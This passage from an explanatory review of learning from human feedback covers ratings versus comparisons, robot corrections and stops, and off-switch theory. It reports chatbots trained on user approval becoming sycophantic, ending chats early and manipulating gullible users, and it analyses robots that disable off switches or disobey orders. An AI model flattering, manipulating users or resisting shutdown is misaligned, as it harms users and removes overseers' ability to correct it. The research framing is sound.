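The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so those rows show how often people disagreed with one another. Comparing was faster and more accurate (or more consistent) than scoring in every task. Differences between strict and lenient raters can't explain this, because each converted comparison used two scores from the same person. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If so, comparing scores from the same rater removes differences in how raters use the scale, but not the errors that scoring itself introduces.

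A score can still carry more information than a comparison, which has only two possible results. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how much noisier scores have to be before comparisons are the better choice. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, noise with standard deviation σ_o affects the perceived difference between two items. Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items or over all pairs of them. The smallest worst-case squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

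for scores: d · σ_c² / n

for comparisons: between 0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · d · σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]. Here B is the furthest that any item's quality can lie from zero, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so collecting more judgements doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons certainly win if

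σ_c > (√5/κ) · σ_o

This guarantee is weak. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ_o is 2, comparisons are certain to do better only when the noise in scores is about 17 times the noise in comparisons, and scores are certain to do better only when their noise is about a hundredth of the noise in comparisons. The theorem doesn't determine which method is better in the wide range between, which includes most realistic cases. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few questions with known answers to measure the noise.

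As comparisons become perfectly reliable (σ_o approaches zero), κ shrinks so fast that the upper limit on the error grows, because someone who always picks the better item reveals the order of the items but not the distances between them.

The researchers also combined the answers of five people at a time to estimate the true numbers. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35, so the less noisy judgements did not produce better estimates on that task.

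### How badly calibrated ratings can still help

Shah and colleagues' theorem treats errors in scores as noise, so it doesn't cover differences between strict and lenient raters. Wang and Shah proved that even when raters' scales differ in unknown ways, their scores can be useful beyond the order they give, contrary to what many researchers believed.

Suppose a strict taster and a lenient taster each try one soup, and a coin toss decides who gets the leek and who gets the cabbage. Neither tastes both, so neither can rank them. Picking the soup with the higher score is no better than guessing, because the lenient taster always gives the higher score and gets the better soup only half the time.

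Wang and Shah's method is to pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, for example

P(pick the higher-scoring item) = ½ · [1 + gap / (1 + gap)]

If the lenient taster gets the leek, the scores are 10 for leek and 1 for cabbage, and with a gap of 9 the method picks leek 95 per cent of the time. If the lenient taster gets the cabbage, the scores are 6 for cabbage and 5 for leek, and with a gap of 1 in cabbage's favour the method picks leek only 25 per cent of the time. On average, the method correctly picks leek 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

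The method works because leniency and quality both widen the gap between the scores when the lenient taster gets the better soup, and partly cancel when that taster gets the worse one. A large gap is therefore a sign that the soup with the higher score is better. Wang and Shah proved that the method beats guessing for any pair of scales, as long as each rater gives better items higher scores. They also proved that no method without a random element can do this in every case. Soups must also be assigned to tasters at random. If the lenient taster always got the worse soup, the method would be right only 25 per cent of the time.

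When raters are well calibrated, the cautious method is less accurate than picking the higher score, which is then always right. In one simulation, the cautious method made about 25 per cent fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were well calibrated, and 9 per cent fewer when one of them added a large constant to every score.

The method also works for longer lists. If each reviewer scores two items, the learner first notes which item each reviewer scored higher, then uses the scores themselves to order any neighbouring items that these comparisons don't settle. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this gets the whole list right more often than any method that uses only rankings.

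These results seem to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments because they assume that people's scores put items in the same order as their direct comparisons would, which those experiments contradict. Wang and Shah acknowledge that this assumption may fail for quick online tasks, and have in mind more careful work, such as reviewing scientific papers. An engineer has more reason to ask for comparisons when raters spend only a few seconds on each answer. If the raters study each answer closely, the engineer can ask for scores and still compare scores from the same rater.

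### Scoring and comparing language model answers

Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback on the same pairs of chatbot answers and reported that the two disagreed about 60 per cent of the time. Most of that disagreement involved ties. The results for the 500 pairs that people judged are as follows.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 41% |
| One shows a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
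| They favour opposite answers | 14% |

Where both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63 per cent of the time. That figure counts a half match when only one side called a tie.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When human judges compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, comparison training raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and rating training raised it by 5.3. When human judges rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points from comparison training and 5.0 from rating training. Each kind of feedback did better than the other when the final test used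 the same kind, so neither test is a neutral way to choose between them.

Newer evidence, mostly from AI judges, favours comparing replies over scoring them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed six possible replies to each of 300 situations. Their assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took about seven judgements per reply with separate scoring and 1.6 with comparison. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, though a test based on rankings may favour comparisons.

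*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) avoids that problem by testing against human ratings. It built a scale from the comparisons of five AI judges and checked how well the scale predicted the order of people's emotional ratings of news items. The scale was right 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring, even though direct scoring used the same format as the human ratings.

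However, seeing the alternatives does not always improve judgement. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) trained a small language model to choose between options. Scoring each option separately was competitive across five benchmarks, though looking at all the options together helped on some tasks.

A few coarse ratings can also add the absolute standard that comparisons lack. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trained reward models on comparisons and then added labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues that discarding ratings would be wasteful because most applications collect them by default and have far more of them than comparisons.

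### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two values and one cutpoint. Chatbot companies get these ratings free from their users, but usually for only one answer to each request, so they can't compare the same person's ratings of two answers to the same request. Most people give no rating. Even if everyone had the same cutpoint, someone may approve of an answer because it was pleasant, while the learner treats the approval as evidence that the answer did them good.

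In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause.

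OpenAI had tested the update before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it shared much of the bias in the training data. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like the testers', even when user tests look good.

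An experiment at Meta shows more directly what happens as approval gets more weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the training data counted every message without one as a negative example. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million real requests.

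| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes several times in a row, and to ask roughly half as many follow-up questions.

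The reward model predicted hearts well, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the share of messages that got one across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. A more accurate model of when people approve would not have corrected this, because approval does not reliably show whether an answer is true or a refusal is right. Han and colleagues treat hearts only as a rough substitute for satisfaction, and they also trained their models to be helpful and safe.

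Even a small share of misleading ratings can do serious harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and only gullible users approved when it encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

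If the model had been unable to tell users apart, ratings from the other 98 per cent would have outweighed those from the gullible users. Because it could, the gullible users' ratings systematically biased how it treated them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Using another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call some of the settings unrealistic, so the study shows that such manipulation can happen but not how often it does.

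Real conversations show a similar link between approval and possible harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could give people false beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's judgements or lead them to act against those values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could partly reflect a real wish to let the chatbot decide.

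Asking people again later would correct some of these ratings. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and soon regretted it, so they might have given a lower rating later. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and might well have given another thumbs-up.

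## What do corrections assume about the person making them?

Ratings show whether someone approves, but not what they would have preferred. Someone who dislikes how a robot carries a mug can push its arm onto a different path, and someone who dislikes a chatbot's draft can rewrite a sentence. A correction usually takes less work than a full demonstration, because the person changes only part of the behaviour. The learner has to decide how much to infer from the change and how much from what the person left alone.

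### Better than before, or the best available?

On a weak reading, a correction means only that the person prefers the new trajectory to the one the system had planned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two trajectories.

On a strong reading, the person chose the best trajectory they could reach for the effort they were willing to spend. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the formula

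P(corrected | original, r) ∝ exp(r(corrected) − λ · distance²)

where the distance is how far the corrected trajectory lies from the original, and λ is the cost of effort.

Suppose a robot carries a mug 60 cm above a table and a person wants it at 10 cm. They push it down, but the arm is stiff and they give up at 40 cm. If the loss from a wrong height is the square of the error, someone who balances loss and effort perfectly will push the mug down by (60 − preferred height) / (1 + λ) cm, where λ is the weight they put on effort. This person pushed it down 20 cm, so their λ is 1.5.

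| Reading | Assumed cost of effort (λ) | Inferred preferred height |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Not needed | Anywhere below 50 cm |
| Strong | 0 | 40 cm |
| Strong | 0.25 | 35 cm |
| Strong | 1.5 | 10 cm |
| Strong | 2 | 0 cm |

The weak reading still holds if the person stops pushing partway, but it leaves many heights possible. The strong reading narrows these to a single height, which is correct only if the learner knows how much the person minds pushing.

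Suppose the push also tilts the mug by 10 degrees. Under the strong reading, the person accepted the tilt because they liked it or because avoiding it would have taken too much effort. The weak reading assumes only that a low, tilted mug is better overall than a high, level one. If the tilt spills the coffee, the correction has made things worse and both readings are wrong.

Some methods use a version of the strong reading that ignores the person's effort. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a reward model to score the person's trajectory above slightly altered copies of it. If the person pushed the mug to 40 cm but would have preferred 38 cm, a copy at 38 cm would still count as worse. In their user study, the method still matched people's intended tasks better than the imitation methods they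 tested against it.

### When one push changes several things

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm yields, then returns to its old path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should learn from the push and change the rest of its path during the same task.

Their reward function is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the mug's distance from the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path to fit the push and calculates how much each feature has changed. It then applies the rule

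new weights = old weights + α · (features of the bent path − features of the original path)

where α sets the size of the step, and plans a new path with the new weights.

This rule comes from the strong formula, but the robot approximates that formula to save time, and the approximation leaves out the penalty on effort. The robot uses only the direction and size of the change. A half-finished push therefore does little harm, because the person can feel where the arm is going and push again if it has not moved far enough.

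Ten people tested the method on three 15-second tasks, in which the robot had to keep a cup upright, keep it low or keep it away from a laptop. The researchers chose the goals and showed them to the participants. The learning arm needed less force and contact time than an arm that returned to its old path, and it followed the desired path more closely. Participants rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm, but found it no more predictable. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not mistake a correction of one feature for another.

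When the robot is learning several weights, a correction can change one that the person didn't mean to change. Suppose a push increases a mug's closeness to the table by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accidentally reduces its uprightness by 0.2. With α = 1, the robot raises the weight on closeness by 0.3 and lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.2, so it now gives less priority to avoiding spills.

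In 2018, Losey, Bajcsy and their co-workers published a remedy that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on uprightness would stay the same. The remedy assumes that people fix one thing at a time and that the intended change is the largest. If the push had made the mug 0.4 less upright, the robot would have wrongly changed the weight on uprightness and left the weight on height unchanged.

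A simulated person who wanted the cup lower tended to pull it towards themselves as well. They had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated only one. Losey and colleagues also report a study in which 12 people used both methods on a real arm.

| Effect of updating one feature at a time | Only the height was wrong | Height and cup angle were both wrong |
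|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the true weights | No clear difference | Better |
| Cup height in the final plan | Worse | Better |
| Cup angle in the final plan | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

Losey and colleagues suggest that the method helps more when the task is more complex. The height may also have been worse because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong feature. Participants felt they had less to undo with the one-feature method, although they knew which method the robot was using. They spent about as much time and force on both methods, and the benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end.

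### When the robot doesn't measure what matters

Both update rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is correcting. Suppose someone twists the robot's wrist to keep a cup upright, but the robot measures only the distance to the table. If the twist happens to lower the cup, the robot learns to carry cups lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot compares its candidate reward functions only with one another and can favor one even if all of them are wrong.

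The remedy in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, is to estimate β afresh for each push. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

estimated β = k / [2λ · (size of real push² − size of gentlest push²)]

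Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, seven for an arm with seven joints. With λ = 1, a push of size 3 gives a β of 5.9 if the gentlest push with the same effect has size 2.9, but only 0.44 if it has size 1. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed it straight down, so a hard twist that lowers it slightly was probably meant for something else.

The robot converts β into a probability that it has the relevant feature, using recorded pushes for which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct. The higher the probability, the closer the robot comes to fully updating its weights, and near zero the weights hardly change.

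In recordings from 12 people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Another 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The table compares the new method with one that uses a fixed β. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two methods were equally good.

| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
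|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning something false in place of the missing feature, without teaching it that feature.

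A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human model. Learning less is reasonable in both cases, but the robot will then learn slowly from someone who finds its arm hard to push.

The method can also miss the problem when a known feature happens to fit the person's input. In a related test with demonstrations, 12 people guided a cup away from their bodies, but the robot did not measure the cup's distance from the body. Some of their routes also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from such a route that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

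### Which mistakes do people correct?

Even the weak reading assumes that the person knows what the robot was about to do. Someone correcting a robot has seen only the start of the original trajectory and must predict the rest, whereas someone making a pairwise comparison sees both trajectories.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and corrected it whenever they saw fit. The robot headed for the right hole in 75 per cent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

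People tended to leave the incompetent robot's mistakes alone and to give the competent robot corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and would correct the incompetent one when it didn't need it.

This matters most for learners that treat silence as approval. The incompetent robot was heading for a mistake in 48 of its 64 trials. If its supervisor let a quarter of those mistakes pass and never corrected a good move, 12 of the 28 uncorrected moves (43 per cent) would be wrong. If the competent robot's supervisor caught all 16 of its mistakes but also corrected 6 of its 48 good moves, every uncorrected move would be good, but 6 of the 22 corrections (27 per cent) would be needless. A learner that assumes one fixed error rate for both supervisors will misjudge at least one of them.

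Effort also affects what people correct. Wang and colleagues found that more precise corrections took more physical effort, as the strong reading assumes. Someone who wants to save effort will therefore fix a fault roughly, or leave it alone if only a precise correction would help. A fault may remain because it is hard to fix, even if the person finds it unacceptable.

People also overlook things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife, who steers it carefully around a hot stove but doesn't consistently keep it away from people. The robot looks for features that the teaching handled inconsistently and discards what it had inferred about those features. It then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in them, and tells the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, starting from this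 revised estimate was up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method. The simulated teaching consisted of demonstrations, but a correction can neglect a feature in the same way.

### What does it mean when nobody takes over?

In a takeover, the person takes the controls for a while and then hands them back. The learner can use what they did while in control, but it also needs a model of when people step in. *MILE* (2025) proposes one that has roughly this form:

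P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the same normal probability function as in Shah and colleagues' formula. The person has to act before the robot does, so the formula here uses what the person expects the robot to do.

Suppose c is 1. If the person's action is two points better than what they expect from the robot, they intervene 84 per cent of the time. If it is half a point better, they intervene 31 per cent of the time, so a lack of intervention is only weak evidence that the robot's action was as good as theirs. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to stop before it hits a glass jar sees no advantage in intervening, and does so only 16 per cent of the time.

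This is more realistic than treating silence as approval, but it predicts that people will step in more often when they expect less of a robot. Wang and colleagues' participants instead tended to leave an incompetent robot's mistakes uncorrected. The model could account for this if correcting such a robot is more tiring, but c would then have to depend on the robot's record as well as the task.

A simpler approach trains the robot to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this works if the person steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, because only the best behaviour then avoids all interventions. If the person steps in only to prevent a particular disaster, many useless policies avoid interventions too. In the paper's example, a supervisor intervenes when a simulated spacecraft descends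 too fast near the ground. A system trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

Their remedy starts from an earlier policy, such as one learned by imitation, and maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [−(chance of intervention) − ω · (departure from the earlier policy)]

where t counts the time steps and ω sets how strongly the robot sticks to what it did before. When nobody intervenes, the robot has no reason to change except to avoid interventions later. Silence therefore doesn't have to mean that an action was good. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the new policy never leads to more interventions than the old one, counting later interventions for less.

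In the experiments, supervisors could stop the system but not take over. The system that only avoided interventions did well when the interventions were highly informative and worse when they were not. The new method improved the earlier policy across a wide range of supervisors, but it needs that policy to already contain useful information about the task, which replaces an assumption about the person with one about the robot.

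### Edits to a chatbot's text

The same question applies to the parts of a text that people leave unedited. Suppose a chatbot drafts a four-paragraph letter, and the user corrects a date in the second paragraph and sends it. The user may have liked the last paragraph, found it dull but good enough, or not read it.

Developers could fine-tune the model on the edited letter as if the user had written all of it. This would make the model more likely to write the dull paragraph again. This is the strong reading, which treats everything the user left alone as their own choice.

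They could instead treat the two versions of the letter as a comparison, which assumes only that the user prefers the one with the right date. If they train with DPO, the words before the date add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel. The words after it may not cancel completely, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. The Bradley–Terry model may also fit such edited pairs badly.

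A letter the user sends unedited gives no second version to compare it with. Counting it as a success assumes the user read it and would have bothered to fix anything they disliked. This assumption is more plausible for a job application than for a quick reply to a colleague.

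## What can be learned from a stop, and what if it came late?

A correction shows the learner at least part of a better trajectory, while a stop shows only that the person wanted the current one to end. But a stop requires very little of the person. Someone who sees a robot mower heading for the flower beds can press the switch without knowing how to steer.

A system can obey a stop, learn from it, or do both. Obeying requires no human model if the switch cuts the power. The mower halts whether its owner pressed the switch out of alarm, out of boredom or by accident, and a late press still saves the remaining flowers. Learning from the stop, so that the mower avoids the flower beds next week, requires an assumption about why the owner pressed the switch at that moment.

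### Three models of the same press

The model of Jeon and colleagues has two options, halting and carrying on. If standing still earns nothing, the reward collected so far is the same for both and cancels out:

P(stop) = 1 / [1 + exp(β · reward still to come)]

Ghosal and colleagues count every possible stopping time as an option:

P(stop after step t) = exp(β · reward of the first t steps) / Σ exp(β · reward of the first k steps), with the sum over every possible stopping point k

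This assumes the person sees the whole planned path in advance and picks where it should end, so it does not account for reaction time.

*MAVRL* uses a hazard model instead. A hazard is the chance that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here it grows with the robot's accumulated mistakes:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_t), with the sum over the steps t from 1 to τ

P(stop after step τ) = h(τ) · Π [1 − h(t)], with the product over all the earlier steps

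Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, λ is how unforgiving the person is, and ρ is how slowly old mistakes fade. The simulations in *MAVRL* used ρ = 0.1, so a mistake counted a tenth as much one step later.

### A stop that comes one step late

Suppose a robot's planned path crosses two squares of grass and then two of mud. Each square of grass adds 1 point, each square of mud subtracts 3, and standing still adds nothing. The learner is given the value of grass but must infer whether mud subtracts 3 points or none.

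| Robot stops after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward if mud costs 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Total reward if mud is harmless | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The person means to stop the robot after step 2, but reacts one step late and stops it after step 3, in the mud. With β = 1, the stopping-time model gives a stop there a probability of 0.285 if mud is harmless and 0.032 if it carries a 3-point penalty. The model treats the stop as deliberate, and someone who minded mud would be unlikely to choose to stop in it, so the learner favours harmless mud by about 9 to 1.

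Under the halt-or-continue model, the same stop has a probability of 0.95 if mud carries its true penalty of 3 points and 0.50 if mud is harmless, so the stop favours the true penalty by about 1.9 to 1. The calculation includes only the square ahead, not the mud the robot has already crossed.

To use the hazard model, we also have to specify what else the robot could have done. Suppose it could have stood still at any time, so that each step into harmful mud is a mistake of 3 points. With λ = 1, the probability of a stop after step 3 is 95 per cent if mud is harmful. If mud were harmless, the robot would have made no mistakes and nobody would ever stop it, so a single press would rule out harmless mud completely. It is safer to allow for accidents, so the table assumes a 1 per cent chance of an accidental press at each step for the hazard model.

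| Model | Evidence from a stop on time | Evidence from a stop one step late |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or continue | 2.0 to 1 for the truth | 1.9 to 1 for the truth |
| Stopping time | 2.3 to 1 for the truth | 8.9 to 1 against the truth |
| Hazard | None | 95 to 1 for the truth |

A habit of reacting late is a systematic bias, so more data makes the stopping-time model worse. After ten such stops, the model's odds that the mud is harmless are about 3 billion to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the evidence from each stop to 1.15 to 1, but it still wrongly favours harmless mud.

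Adding the delay to the model works better. If the learner thinks the person is equally likely to react on time or one step late, a stop after step 3 could be a late attempt to stop after step 2. The evidence then favours the truth by 1.2 to 1. The learner doesn't need to know the exact delay, as long as it considers the true delay possible.

The halt-or-continue model did well here partly because there was more mud ahead. Suppose the path is grass, grass, mud, grass, and the person again stops the robot after step 3. Only grass lies ahead, so the learner infers that the person dislikes grass. If it is deciding whether grass gains or loses 1 point, it favours the wrong answer by 2.7 to 1, and it learns nothing about mud.

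The example also assumed that there is no penalty for standing in mud. If the penalty is 3 points for every moment in the mud, halting there is as bad as walking through the last square, and the late stop gives the halt-or-continue model no information. The same problem is more serious when a robot has stopped on someone's foot.

The hazard model has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for people looking ahead. Someone who sees the mud coming can stop the robot before it makes a mistake. If the learner also considers the possibility that walking on grass loses 1 point, it will favour that explanation by about 25 to 1, because the robot would then already have made a mistake when it was stopped.

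Longer delays also distort the hazard model's estimate of how bad the mud is. A stop after step 3 favours a penalty of 3 points over one of half a point by 2.4 to 1. A stop after step 4 favours half a point by about 5 to 1, because the model treats a slow reaction as tolerance of the mud.

### What does it mean when nobody presses the button?

If the person looks away and the robot crosses all four squares, the stopping-time model favours harmless mud by about 180 to 1 and the hazard model by about 540 to 1. The halt-or-continue model gives about 200 to 1 if the learner assumes the person chose at the edge of the mud. In all three models, one lapse of attention misleads the learner far more than one late stop.

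*MAVRL* treats a trajectory without a stop as right-censored, meaning that the observation ended before a stop happened. The learner therefore doesn't assume that the person would never have stopped the robot. But it still counts every step without a stop as one where an attentive person chose not to stop it.

A learner can allow for lapses in its model. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the person wasn't watching, the hazard model's odds fall from 540 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the chance of a lapse is ε, one trajectory without a stop can shift the odds towards harmless mud by at most a factor of 1/ε.

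This limit applies to each lapse, however many trajectories the lapse covers. If someone leaves for the afternoon and the robot crosses the mud ten times, a learner that treats the crossings as ten independent chances to object will multiply the odds from all ten and reach about 8 billion to 1. There was only one lapse, so the odds should still be about 10 to 1. Knowing when the person was in the room would help the learner more than watching further crossings.

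### Would a robot leave its off switch alone?

A robot that maximises a reward function may have a reason to disable its off switch if it can, because it can't finish its task once someone turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that is unsure what the person wants would leave the switch alone.

In the off-switch game, a robot has a plan worth U points to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

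Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan gains 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it loses 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because they will block the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

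A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, so it has no reason to wait for them. If it expects them to make any mistakes, it has a reason to act without waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

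For people who make random mistakes, the paper uses the Boltzmann rule, so the person permits a plan with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−β · U)]. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² · (average slope of the permission curve) − |μ| · (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

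The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on U, and it grows as the robot becomes less certain. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random.

A simpler case shows what this requires of the human model. If a plan gains or loses the same number of points, and the robot thinks it is probably good, waiting beats acting only when

chance that the person decides correctly > robot's confidence that the plan is good

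With one point at stake, someone with β = 1 decides correctly 73 per cent of the time. A robot will wait for their decision if it is 60 per cent sure of its plan, but not if it is 90 per cent sure.

Underestimating β need not make a robot ignore the switch, so the earlier advice to err low on β can still hold. A low β makes the robot give less weight to the switch, but it also makes the robot less sure of what it has learned. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between two opposite reward functions and learns from comparisons between options that differ by one point. The two effects then cancel exactly. Whatever β it assumes, the robot waits if the number of points at stake is greater than the number of answers by which one reward function leads the other. With five points at stake, it waits while the lead is four answers or fewer.

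The cancellation fails if the robot starts with a strong prior. For example, if its initial odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the plan, it has had no feedback yet and five points are at stake, it waits only if it assumes a β above 0.44. The cancellation also fails if the robot uses different values of β for comparisons and stops.

Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the game is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

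### Orders from people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, learns from them and may disobey. If the robot's model of the person is right, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants never does worse on average than obeying every order, and does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can improve more on obedience when the person is less reliable, but it also takes longer to learn. If its model is wrong, disobeying can lead to worse results than obeying.

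A wrong β again does no harm to a robot that can rescale the rewards and picks the reward function that best fits the orders. But it can change the actions of a robot that combines the orders with prior beliefs, as in the 9 to 1 example. Milli and colleagues conclude that the theoretically optimal method may be less robust than the cruder one.

Missing features are more dangerous. Suppose a robot measures only its own speed and can reverse, stand still or drive forwards, at speeds of −1, 0 and 1. Driving forwards is best if the person likes speed, and reversing is best if they dislike it, so no preference about speed makes standing still the single best action. If a child runs into the robot's path and the person orders it to stop, the robot can't explain the order by any such preference and won't follow it. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if the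 ordered action is best under at least one reward function it considers.

In simulations, robots whose models of human preferences left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still learned to outperform robots that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include the doubtful ones rather than risk leaving out something relevant.

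The paper also gives the robot a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys all of the first ten orders. Then, for each order separately, it finds the reward function that fits best and checks whether the order would be the best action under that function. Orders nearly always pass this check when the robot has the right features. If they often fail, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and made them no worse in the long run when none were missing.

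### When the robot's mistake explains away the stop

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch results fail in just the situations where people most need a switch. A stop can raise the robot's probability that continuing is bad only if that probability starts above zero, and a programming error can set it to zero.

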